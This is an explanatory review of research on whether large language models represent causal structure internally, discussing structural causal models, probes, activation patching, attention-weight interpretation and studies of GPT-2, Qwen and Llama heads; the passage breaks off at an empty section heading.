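# Do Large Language Models Represent Causal Structure Internally? What Attention Patterns and Probes Show

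## What would it mean for a language model to represent causal structure?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, and the trained models can answer many questions about cause and effect, such as whether smoking leads to lung cancer. Causal structure means which variables or events directly cause which others, either in the world or in the situation a text describes. A model might answer causal questions correctly because something inside it stands for that structure, or only because the right words tend to follow such questions in its training text. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations mainly in two ways. Some analyse attention patterns, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. Others train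 small classifiers, called probes, on the vectors a model computes as it processes text.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models share an architecture called the transformer. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so that "sprinkler" may become two tokens. It turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. The vector that the transformer holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, write the update as

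z(t, l) = z(t, l−1) + a(t, l) + m(t, l)

where z(t, l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l, a is the contribution of attention, and m is the contribution of a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds to the old state and does not overwrite it, so what an early layer writes can survive to the end. The feed-forward network works on one token at a time. Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

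Each layer contains many attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them short vectors. It compares the query of token i with the keys of the tokens that i may draw on, converts the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and passes the correspondingly weighted mixture of values to token i. The table of one head's weights for one input is its attention matrix, and row i shows how much token i draws from each token. In GPT-style models a rule called the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. For the input "Rain wets grass", with one token per word and invented numbers, a head might have this matrix:

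| | Rain | wets | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **wets** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **grass** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The mask produces the three zeros and also the 1 in the top row, because the first token can attend only to itself. Much of the table's apparent structure would therefore be there whatever the sentence meant. The mask also explains why experimenters so often read the hidden state of the last token. As *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, only that position has access to the whole input.

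To train a probe, a researcher collects hidden states from a frozen model, labels each with some property of its input, and fits a small classifier or regressor to predict the label. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the hidden state h by a learned weight vector w, adds a constant b, and converts the result into a probability. Training it amounts to searching for a direction in the space of hidden states along which the property varies. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, find much better support for the claim that some features are linear than for the claim that all are. A linear probe may therefore fail because the information is present in another form. It may also succeed because it learned the task from its own training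 labels, which is why careful studies add controls.

Activation patching changes a model's hidden state rather than only reading it. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves the hidden state of one token at one layer. The researcher then runs the model twice on "The capital of Italy is", first normally, which gives Rome, and then with the saved French state copied into the same token position and layer. If the output moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied state carried information that the output depends on. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that some researchers call this method causal tracing, and that repeating it over many components can identify the ones responsible for a given behaviour.

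### Rain, sprinkler, wet grass

The standard formal account of causation in this literature is the structural causal model (SCM). An SCM includes a causal graph, which has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. It also has a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which represents whatever the SCM leaves out.

Take a lawn. Rain falls on 30 percent of days. A gardener runs the sprinkler on half of the dry days, at random, and never on a rainy one. The grass is wet if it rains or the sprinkler runs, and nothing else wets it. With R for rain, S for sprinkler, W for wet grass, and 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rules are:

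- R = U₁, where the noise term U₁ is 1 with probability 0.3
- S = (1 − R) × U₂, where U₂ is 1 with probability 0.5
- W = the larger of R and S (here the noise term does nothing)

The graph has three arrows: from rain to sprinkler, from rain to wet grass, and from sprinkler to wet grass.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such a system into three levels. The lowest, association, covers what seeing one thing indicates about another. The sprinkler is off on 65 percent of days, 30 percent with rain and 35 percent without. Given that it is off, the chance of wet grass is 0.30/0.65, or about 46 percent.

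The next level is intervention, which Pearl writes as do(·). If someone disconnects the sprinkler, only rain can wet the lawn, and P(W = 1 | do(S = 0)) is 30 percent. This is lower than P(W = 1 | S = 0) because the gardener's leaving the sprinkler off is evidence of rain, while disconnecting it is not.

The highest level is the counterfactual, a question about how a particular case would have gone if something had been different. For example, the sprinkler ran yesterday and the grass was wet, and the question is whether the grass would have been wet with the sprinkler off. The gardener never waters in the rain, so it did not rain yesterday, and the grass would have been dry. All three questions concern wet grass with the sprinkler off, but the probabilities are 46 percent, 30 percent and zero.

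A record of what happened each day is not enough to answer questions above the lowest level. A record of only rain and the sprinkler fits the rules above, but it fits equally well a world in which the sprinkler runs on a random 35 percent of days and prevents rain, with rain on 46 percent of the remaining days. Every frequency in the record is the same in both worlds, but if someone forces the sprinkler on, the chance of rain is 30 percent in the first and zero in the second. Pearl claims that, in general, no amount of passive observation can settle an interventional question without causal assumptions from elsewhere. Given the causal graph, we can calculate the chance of wet grass if the sprinkler is turned off by taking the chance for each kind of weather and weighting it by how common that weather is: 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3. A representation of causal structure would therefore make it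 possible to answer questions about actions from a record of observations.

Two variables can also be correlated when neither causes the other, because a third variable, called a confounder, causes both. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example that countries which eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Wealth plausibly causes both.

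### Three senses of "causal"

Papers on language models use the word "causal" in several senses, sometimes on the same page. It can refer to the causal structure that a text describes, such as rain wetting grass. It can also refer to the causal mask, which lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words, regardless of cause and effect. In the sentence "The grass was wet because it had rained", the effect comes before the cause, so the mask lets information flow from "wet" to "rained" but not from "rained" to "wet", which is the direction of causation.

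The remaining sense concerns experiments on the network's own parts. A transformer literally fits the definition of an SCM. McGrath and colleagues treat the input as the external conditions and the hidden states and attention outputs as variables that follow from it by fixed rules, so the diagram of the computation is itself a causal graph. Patching a state is then an intervention in Pearl's sense. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and found that a later layer often compensated for part of the lost effect, which they call self-repair. Such experiments give us causal knowledge about the network, but no evidence that the network has causal knowledge about anything else. A pocket calculator also has a causal graph, made of switches and registers, but it does not represent the causes of inflation when an economist uses it. McGrath and colleagues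 explicitly do not claim that networks form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally.

The senses of "causal" are easiest to confuse when they occur in the same experiment. For example, a researcher may intervene on a hidden state in a model with a causal mask to find out whether that state represents the fact that rain wets grass. Only the relation between rain and grass is causal structure in the sense that matters here.

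### What the representation could be of

"The model represents causal structure" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them need not carry over to the others.

A model might represent a graph over tokens, with arrows between positions in the input, or a graph over the variables the text describes, such as rain, sprinkler and wet grass. The attention matrix can easily be read as a graph over tokens, because it has a number for every pair of positions. But if a paragraph mentions the sprinkler three times and each mention takes two tokens, six positions correspond to a single variable. A graph over variables would have to stay the same no matter how often or in what order the text names them.

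A weaker possibility is that the model represents only the direction of one relation, for instance that smoking causes cancer and not the reverse. This is a single yes-or-no fact, whereas even three variables allow 25 causal graphs. Knowing such facts for every pair of variables still may not determine the graph. If rain wets the path and a wet path is slippery, then rain causes slipperiness whether or not the graph also has a direct arrow from rain to slipperiness.

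Lastly, a model might represent the hidden variables that generated its text, which the text never states but which determine what can come next. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a well-known case in which researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its hidden states. A board position is not a causal graph, though it is one of the causes of the list of moves.

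For each of these, a model can encode a property without using it. A hidden state encodes a property if a probe can read the property from it. The model uses the property if changing that part of the state changes the output as predicted. For example, a probe might detect from a hidden state whether a sentence contained the word "because", even though the rest of the network doesn't use that information. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of work on grammar, makes the general point that probing is correlational, and that only interventions on internal states can show that the information affects behaviour.

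*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) sets a higher bar for encoding. A probe must recover the answer the text supports and give the opposite answer on a minimal pair, a second input that differs only in the property under study. Comparable directions that should carry no signal must also perform at chance. This bar seems sensible, since a probe that only picks up vocabulary would often meet the first requirement and fail the others. These requirements test only encoding, and Ding and Zhang test separately whether the model uses the information, by erasing or replacing parts of the hidden state.

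### Why right answers do not settle the matter

A much simpler approach is to ask the model causal questions. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, a behavioural study, did this and reported that methods built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored well above earlier methods, reaching 97 percent on deciding which of two variables causes the other and 92 percent on a set of counterfactual questions. Zečević and colleagues make the best-known argument against reading much into such scores.

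If observation alone cannot answer interventional questions, a system trained to predict text should learn only associations. Yet language models often answer interventional questions correctly. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević et al., 2023) explains this by proposing that the text already contains the answers. Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains and inferring the relation under suitable assumptions, or by reading the Wikipedia article. On this account, a model trained on the article treats "altitude lowers temperature" as just a string that tends to occur in certain contexts, and predicting it requires only correlation.

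To make this precise, Zečević and colleagues define a "meta SCM", a causal model whose variables are facts about another causal model. Suppose a country's wealth (Z) is decided by a fair coin, and its chocolate consumption (X) and number of laureates (Y) are each high only if wealth is high and a separate fair coin lands heads. Among countries with high chocolate consumption, half have many laureates. But if a country were made to eat more chocolate, its chance of having many laureates would be one quarter, the same as for any country. A meta SCM adds a variable whose value is the causal graph itself, as an encyclopedia article might state it. Someone who observes that variable sees that no arrow runs from X to Y, and can give the interventional answer, one quarter, without doing an experiment. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which give the right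 causal answer only where their training data contained the fact and reproducing it minimised training error.

They present this as a conjecture and say what a proof would need, including identifying the process that put the causal facts into the training text, which they regard as close to infeasible. They tested older models on 20 questions about chains, of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45 percent right and Meta's OPT 20 percent, while GPT-4 got all of them, possibly because an earlier version of the questions was in its training data. GPT-4 was also right on all six chains built from invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong". Six items are very few, but this result is some evidence against the strict form of the conjecture. No article states that Quab causes anything, so the model must at least have learned a pattern that applies to new variables,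 not just recalled a fact.

The milder point, that a correct answer may come from something other than causal reasoning, has held up very well. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no causal questions with their correct answers. Recent models regularly score above 90 percent on it. Clarke and colleagues deleted the sentences that give the background and the causal graph, which left the questions with no determinate answer, but five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They also tried deleting some or all of the probabilities, either alone or along with that text. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above it.

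One shortcut works on the many questions that give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether imposing the treatment would raise it. Comparing those two probabilities nearly always gives the right yes or no. This answers the associational question instead of the question about intervention, but the yes-or-no format hides the substitution. A random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no grasp of language, averaged 87 percent after training on superficial features of the questions. Clarke and colleagues think it likely that current models met CLadder data in training. Nobody outside the companies can check this for closed models, but the deletion result is damaging whether or not it is true.

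Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Ding and Zhang gave Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, a prompt stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. The model's answer followed common sense instead of the stipulation, but a probe on its hidden state returned the answer that the stipulation supported. Ding and Zhang distinguish four cases by whether the internal signal is present and whether the model's answer is right. They use "causal parrot" for the case where the answer is right but the signal is absent. This is narrower than Zečević and colleagues' use of the term. Their conjecture is about where an answer came from, and a fact that came from Wikipedia may well leave a signal in the hidden state that a probe can read.

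The strongest direct reply to the parrot argument is an objection to its premise about the data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that a model can learn passively from data that are not merely observational. Scientific papers, and even accounts of somebody debugging a program, record what people did, what happened next and why, so they contain the results of interventions even though the model only reads about them.

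They support this with an experiment on a small transformer-based agent, which learned by imitating an expert who worked on systems of five variables. The expert first intervened on each variable to see what it affected, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but at test time it had a strong influence. The agent detected the new link through its own interventions and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of them based on correlations. The researchers also gave a 70-billion-parameter language model four worked examples of a related task, in which the relevant feature of an object was, say, its colour or shape. The model could then handle a case where the relevant feature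 was texture, provided the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

This shows that a model trained only on text is not necessarily limited to correlations, but it does not establish that ordinary pretraining generally produces such strategies. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent had expert demonstrations and could intervene for itself, and that the graphs were small. Their evidence is also behavioural, so it makes an internal representation of causal structure more plausible but does not show that one exists.

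Richens and Everitt give a theoretical argument for the same view. They prove that when an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an approximate causal model of that environment can be reconstructed from the decisions alone. The reconstruction becomes exact as the decisions become optimal. The proof covers decisions that do not themselves alter the environment, and it requires the agent to handle interventions on every relevant variable. A language model that scores just as well when the causal graph is removed from the question has not shown that kind of robustness. The theorem also concerns what the decisions jointly imply, so an enormous lookup table with the right decision for every change would satisfy its conditions even though no part of the table would look like a graph.

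A language model may have learned "altitude lowers temperature" from an encyclopedia, as Zečević and colleagues suppose, but that leaves open how the model represents it. The model may hold a loose association between phrases, or something that works like an arrow from altitude to temperature, which it can use to answer questions the encyclopedia doesn't cover. Either would produce a yes to the direct question of whether altitude affects temperature. The difference would have to appear in the model's hidden states, and in how its answers change when someone alters those states.

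## How do attention heads respond to sentences about cause and effect?

Attention weights are the easiest part of a transformer to inspect, because every head computes a table of them for every input. In *Causal Interventions on Causal Paths*, Lee, Lum and colleagues (2024) searched these tables for signs of causal reasoning in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They measured where attention went in sentences in which a single word marks the causal relation, such as "Alice went to the craft fair because she wants to buy handmade gifts". They then used activation patching to find heads that respond when such a sentence stops making sense.

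### Attention between the clauses

Lee and colleagues built their sentences from templates. Those with "because" put the effect first, as in the example about Alice. Those with "so" put the cause first: "Bob and Chris got work to do so they are [adjective] to [verb]". For each head, the researchers calculated how much of its attention falls on the connective and how much passes between the two clauses.

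Write α(i, j) for the weight that token i gives to token j. The causal mask prevents the first clause from attending to the second, so the clause-to-clause share of a head is

share = (sum of α(i, j) for i in the second clause and j in the first) / (sum of all α(i, j))

Every row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so the denominator is just the number of tokens. The share for the connective has the same denominator and, on top, all the weights that tokens give to the connective. (The formulas printed in the paper depart from this description in two places. They multiply the weights by the value vectors, which would give a head's output instead of its weights, and for the connective they add up the attention it pays instead of the attention it receives.)

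Lee and colleagues found heads throughout the network that attend to the connective, with somewhat more of them in the earlier layers. The heads with the largest shares of clause-to-clause attention were mostly in the first two or three layers. The researchers conclude that GPT-2 handles the syntax of causal sentences in these early layers.

To interpret such a share, we need to know what it would be for a head that ignored meaning. One such head spreads its attention evenly over all the positions that the mask permits. In a ten-token sentence with five tokens in the first clause, then the connective, then four in the second clause, token 7 is the first of the second clause. It can attend to seven positions, five of them in the first clause, so it gives that clause 5/7 of its attention. The next three tokens give it 5/8, 5/9 and 5/10. The total is about 2.39, which divided by ten tokens gives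 a share of 0.24. The connective's share, calculated the same way, is about 0.06. With four tokens before the connective and five after it, the clause-to-clause share would be 0.26, so the share also depends on the lengths of the clauses.

GPT-2 small has a head of this kind. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) shows one in the first layer that spreads its attention roughly evenly over the preceding tokens. It would score about 0.24 on a ten-token "because" sentence, and exactly the same if "and" replaced "because". Lee and colleagues wrote non-causal versions of their templates, with "and", "while" or "but" as the connective, but they don't report how the attention shares in the two versions compare. Without that comparison, we can learn from the result where GPT-2 links one clause to another, but not whether those heads respond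 to causation.

The direction of the attention is no more informative. In a "because" sentence like the earlier one about wet grass, the mask lets the words of the cause attend to those of the effect, and the reverse holds in a "so" sentence. Lee and colleagues accordingly label the attention they measured as cause-to-effect or effect-to-cause, but the mask and the word order determine which label applies, regardless of what the model has learned. A head that always attends to the first clause would switch labels whenever the connective changed, even though its behavior stayed the same.

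### Attention sinks

Another possible explanation for the concentration in the early layers is that heads there pay little attention to the first token, as Vig and Belinkov observed. On ordinary Wikipedia sentences, they found that 57 percent of all attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token, and that some heads sent more than 97 percent of theirs to it. A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is useful, and the first token seems to be the default place to put them. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. Vig and Belinkov left this attention out of their analysis because it was uninformative.

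If a head sends all its attention to the sink in the ten-token sentence, its share depends on where the sink is. When the sink is the first word of the sentence, all the attention from the last four tokens counts as clause-to-clause attention, and the share is 0.40. When the sink is an end-of-text marker before the sentence, as in Lee and colleagues' patching experiments, the same attention falls outside both clauses, and the share is zero. (Excluding the marker from the total as well would make the share depend on whatever attention the head gave to other tokens.) If the marker counts towards the total, deep heads would score lower than early heads because only the deep heads use the sink. This would produce the pattern Lee and colleagues found without any effect of causal syntax. Their paper does not explain how they treated the first token when calculating the shares, so this explanation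 is only a possibility.

After Vig and Belinkov removed attention to the first token, the remaining attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers. Many heads in the earliest layers seemed to attend to tokens based on their position, whatever the words were. This fits poorly with the idea that GPT-2 handles syntax in its first two or three layers.

Sinks also show that a large weight need not move much information. Token i receives token j's value vector multiplied by the weight. If the sink's value vector has length 0.1 and another word's has length 5, a weight of 0.9 on the sink contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on the other word contributes one of length 0.5. Value-weighted attention therefore replaces α(i, j) with α(i, j) × ‖v(j)‖, where ‖v(j)‖ is the length of j's value vector. This better measures how much information a head moves, although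 later layers may not use that information.

### Heads that react to nonsense

Lee and colleagues used five templates and nearly 31,000 examples for the patching experiment, with templates such as "Mary went to the [location] so she wants to [action]". They replaced the location or object with one that made the sentence absurd, ran GPT-2 on both versions, and swapped the output of one attention head at a time between the two runs to measure how much the final scores changed. A few heads in the middle and late layers stood out in most templates, especially 11.2, 10.0 and 8.8. The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero, so 11.2 is in the last layer.

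This is better evidence than the attention shares because it shows that these heads affect the output. It is less clear what they contribute. The two versions of each sentence differ in the location or object but have the same connective, so a head that merely associates libraries with reading would pass the test. If Mary went to the library, "read" is a likely continuation and "swim" is not, whether the next clause begins with "so" or "and". We would learn more by repeating the experiment with "and" in both versions and checking whether the same heads stand out.

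At least one of the three heads also has another function. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes an experiment in which a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. Head 10.0 was among the heads that most strongly promoted the prompt's version, apparently by copying the relevant word. It may copy the location or object in Lee and colleagues' sentences in much the same way.

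The heads with large clause-to-clause attention shares are in the early layers, while the heads identified by patching are in the later ones. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-2 first detects the syntax of a causal sentence and later processes its meaning. But their patching experiment could not detect an early head that responded specifically to "because", since both versions contain the same connective. Their claim about early syntax detection is therefore supported only by the attention shares.

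### Chinese and English chains

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the order of cause and effect. Their dataset, BICAUSE, has 400 causal chains from everyday life, each in matching Chinese and English versions. A forward chain reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads." The reversed form begins with the aroma and works back to the toaster. The model then has to complete a sentence such as "Therefore, if toaster heats, the final result is". The researchers concentrated on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba that does well in both languages.

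Wang and colleagues measured the average attention that the tokens in each part of a causal chain receive from later tokens, and summed this over the heads in a layer. In forward Chinese chains, the cause received the most attention, followed by the intermediate effect and then the final effect. In English the attention was more even, and the effects received somewhat more than the cause. When the Chinese chain was reversed, much of the attention moved to the final effect, which now came first. Reversing the chains lowered accuracy from 91.2 percent to about 77 percent in Chinese, but only from 91.0 to 88.5 percent in English. Their explanation is that Chinese writers usually put the cause first, so the model has learned to treat whatever comes first as the cause, whereas English writers use both orders freely.

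Their own results for larger models count against the last step of this explanation. In Qwen1.5-7B, attention also shifted markedly when the chain was reversed, especially in Chinese, but accuracy on Chinese chains rose.

| Model | Chinese, forward (%) | Chinese, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 91.8 | 94.0 |
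| Qwen1.5-72B | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.5 | 81.5 |

Mistral-7B, from another developer, did get worse. But if a model can shift its attention this way and still answer correctly, the shift alone can't cause the errors.

Position is also a problem for the attention measure. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives more to a token near the start of a text than to one near the end, because the tokens just after an early token divide their attention among fewer tokens. In a text of 20 tokens, such a head gives the first token an average of 0.14 from the tokens after it, and the tenth token 0.07. An attention sink would increase this difference. Wang and colleagues correct for the length of the text and for the number of tokens in each part, but neither correction removes the extra attention that earlier tokens get. Reversing the chain changes which event comes first, so some of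 the attention would move to the final effect even in a model that didn't represent causation at all. This makes the attention to "the cause" in a forward chain hard to interpret, though it doesn't explain why Chinese and English differ.

Wang and colleagues also compared hidden states at the last token of the chain, using only items the model had solved in both versions being compared. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The forward Chinese and English versions were the most alike in most layers, and the two Chinese orders were the least alike in the middle layers. By the final layers, all the versions were quite similar. The researchers regard this convergence as a shared understanding that forms when causal reasoning succeeds.

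That is possible, but the comparison leaves out the cases that would test it. If the states were equally similar on items the model got wrong, the similarity would have no special connection with success. If the states for the toaster chain were just as similar to those for an unrelated chain, they might only reflect that the model is about to begin a new sentence. The task is also fairly simple, since the text states the answer word for word and the model only has to copy the last clause of a forward chain or the first clause of a reversed one.

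### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Researchers were debating how to interpret attention weights well before anyone applied them to causal sentences. The debate began with text classifiers that had a single attention layer, where people presented the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if this practice were sound, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and substantially different weights should change the prediction.

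Neither held reliably in their main models, which were recurrent networks that read text in both directions. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure (how much the output responds to small changes in the input) was about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. On newsgroup posts it was around 0.1. They could also replace the learned weights with very different ones and get the same answer. For one negative review, the model's attention focused on the word "waste", but weights that focused on "was" instead gave practically the same prediction.

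In simpler models that process each word separately before averaging, the correlation was much higher, at about 0.65 on both datasets. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network the vector for "waste" already contains information from the words around it. The same is true of a transformer after its first layer. A late head that attends to the position of "library" receives the information earlier layers have collected there, which may include much of the rest of the clause. The weight between two positions can therefore involve information from other words, which already makes it difficult to read a whole attention matrix as a causal graph.

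Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by their effect on the classifier's decision. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others and reran the rest of the classifier. In 84 to 90 percent of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the top item nor removing a random one changed the decision. Still, the top item usually had more effect than a random one. When they kept removing items until the decision changed, ranking by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. They conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

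*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), the best-known reply, objects that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and treated each weight as free to vary. A trained model computes its weights from its hidden states, so it might never produce Jain and Wallace's alternative weights. The paper proposes tests that take the rest of the model into account. In one, researchers train a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention.

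I think this is a good objection to the claim that attention is meaningless, but it doesn't support inferring causes from a heatmap. Even if a model could not have attended differently, its attention may have little effect. The early evidence may not apply to language models anyway. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that most of the dispute concerned text classifiers, in which even random attention weights do little harm. In translation, replacing the learned weights with uniform ones makes the output much worse.

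Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, defend attention as a way to explain transformer output. They isolate the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the output on tasks that depend on context. If so, the full matrix contains an explanation mixed with material that has no effect, and researchers still have to separate the two.

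Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested whether four attention heads in GPT-2 small affect the model's predictions. Earlier work had found that these heads regularly attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey and Linzen gave the model openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of "amused", which suits the woman, and "dusty", which suits the window. They then forced all four heads to attend only to "window". On a scale where 1 means the model behaves as if the woman were the only noun and 0 means it behaves as if the window were, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject.

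They also compared the four heads with randomly chosen sets of four. On the pairs of continuations, the random heads had the larger effect in 12 percent of resampled comparisons, so the original four did not clearly stand out. On a measure that covers all possible next words, the figure was 3.5 percent, which is modest evidence that the original four have a larger effect than random heads. The study covers 48 sentences of one type and tests grammatical subjects rather than causes. But it used the same model as Lee and colleagues, and it shows that an attention pattern that looks exactly right may have little effect on the model's predictions. Researchers could run a similar test on heads that link the clauses of a "because" sentence, by forcing them to attend to other words and checking whether the model still captures the causal relation.

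### Removing heads

Head ablation is a blunter test that removes a head's contribution and measures how much worse the model does. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, which is less likely to put the model into a state it would never normally reach. Unlike a heatmap, ablation can show that a model needs a head for some task. It doesn't reveal what the head does, and a head may contribute to the task even if removing it leaves performance unchanged. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review by Kadem and Zheng (2026), describes a case in which two heads do the same job. Removing either one has little effect, and only removing both reveals that the job matters. The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed can also hide a head's contribution, because later layers may compensate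 for its removal.

Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, too many to test every combination. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) search with an optimiser instead. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjust all the gates together so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible, without changing the model's weights. They do this twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. If a head's gate stays high both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays low both times, the head hurts performance. If the gate follows the pressure, the head makes no difference.

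Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On commonsense questions, about 27 percent of heads helped and 65 percent made no difference. On mathematics, about 53 percent helped. These proportions hardly varied between models, but which heads helped varied a great deal between runs. In the 3-billion-parameter base model, 75 percent of heads helped with the commonsense questions in at least one of ten runs, but only 4.5 percent helped in all ten. Many different subsets of heads seem to be enough for the task, and whether a given head matters seems to depend on which others are active.

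The "causal" in the method's name refers to interventions on the network, and none of the tasks isolates causal reasoning. Still, the result is a reason for caution about single-head results like 11.2, 10.0 and 8.8. Patching one head at a time shows what each head does while all the others work normally, so it would not reveal whether another set of heads could take over.

### Evidence from larger models

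The study closest to a replication in larger models is *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026), which tests Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Bhattacharyya and Wein did not measure attention shares as Lee and colleagues did, but their patching experiment changes the connective, which Lee and colleagues kept fixed. The models must choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam" and the same sentence with "yet" in place of "so". To prevent the models from simply pairing "so" with "able", the researchers included sentences like "She breaks rules, so she was unable to join the team."

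In Llama, copying attention outputs in early to middle layers at the position of "so" or "yet" could switch the answer. At the last token of the prompt, this worked only in later middle layers. Copying a layer's full output at that token switched the answer starting around layer 15 of 32. So the information appears to start at the connective and reach the final position about halfway through the network. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' general picture, in which early layers register the connective and later ones use it, though the early stage extends well beyond the first two or three layers.

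It is less clear that the information is about causes. "John studied hard, yet he failed" makes sense only because studying normally helps people pass. The "so" sentence and the "yet" sentence depend on the same causal link and differ in whether the expected result occurred. Patching between them should find where the model represents that difference, but the model could represent the link itself somewhere else.

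Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, compared causal connectives with many others. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium to choose between two endings, so that it should pick "he goes to the canteen" after "Bob is hungry, so" and "the canteen is closed" after "Bob is hungry, but". For each of 13 relations, including reason ("because"), result ("so"), contrast and temporal order, they searched for the connections between model components that mattered most to this choice. On average across the relations, about 200 connections were enough to recover roughly 90 percent of the model's preference for the right ending. The two causal relations had lower scores than most.

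The sets of connections for different relations overlapped heavily, with any two sharing between 80 and 120 of their top 200. The model therefore uses many of the same connections for "because" as for "then" or "for example". Miao and Kan also looked for connections that aren't used for simpler tasks such as handling negation and synonyms. They found these only from about the middle of the network upwards, which again doesn't fit the idea that the first few layers recognise causal relations. GPT-2 large gave similar results.

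All these experiments depend on a connective. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, instead gave people and 46 language models short scenes in which they had to infer an outcome or a cause. One scene was "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___." The right answer is "colder", but people and models often chose "warmer".

To see which attention heads were responsible, the researchers changed one thing in a scene at a time and patched each head in turn. Some changes affected the correct answer, such as moving the soup from the table to the stove, while others should have made no difference, such as turning the soup into coffee. Some heads responded mainly to the relevant relations and others mainly to the irrelevant content. In Google's gemma-4-12b, removing the content-sensitive heads reduced the match between the model's answers and people's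 more than removing random heads did, while removing the relation-sensitive heads reduced it less than removing random heads did.

People answered only 71 percent of the questions correctly, so a model can match their answers without reasoning well about causes. Accuracy is the more relevant measure. The content-sensitive heads also mattered more for accuracy, though the statistical evidence was much weaker. The model analyzed most closely was the one that best matched human answers, but it got only 61 percent of these two-option questions right, so there was little successful causal inference to explain through its heads. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90 and 87 percent on the same questions, but the analysis of heads did not include them.

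## Can an attention matrix be read as a causal graph?

Most of the studies above interpret a few weights or heads at a time, but researchers at Intel Labs have proposed a way to interpret a whole attention matrix. In *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023) argue that the last attention layer of a trained transformer estimates a structural causal model of its input, with one variable per token. Standard statistical tests could then recover the causal graph from the attention matrix alone. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to GPT-style models in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*. If they are right, running a sentence through a model once is enough to get a causal graph of that sentence, without further training or other data.

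### From total effects to attention weights

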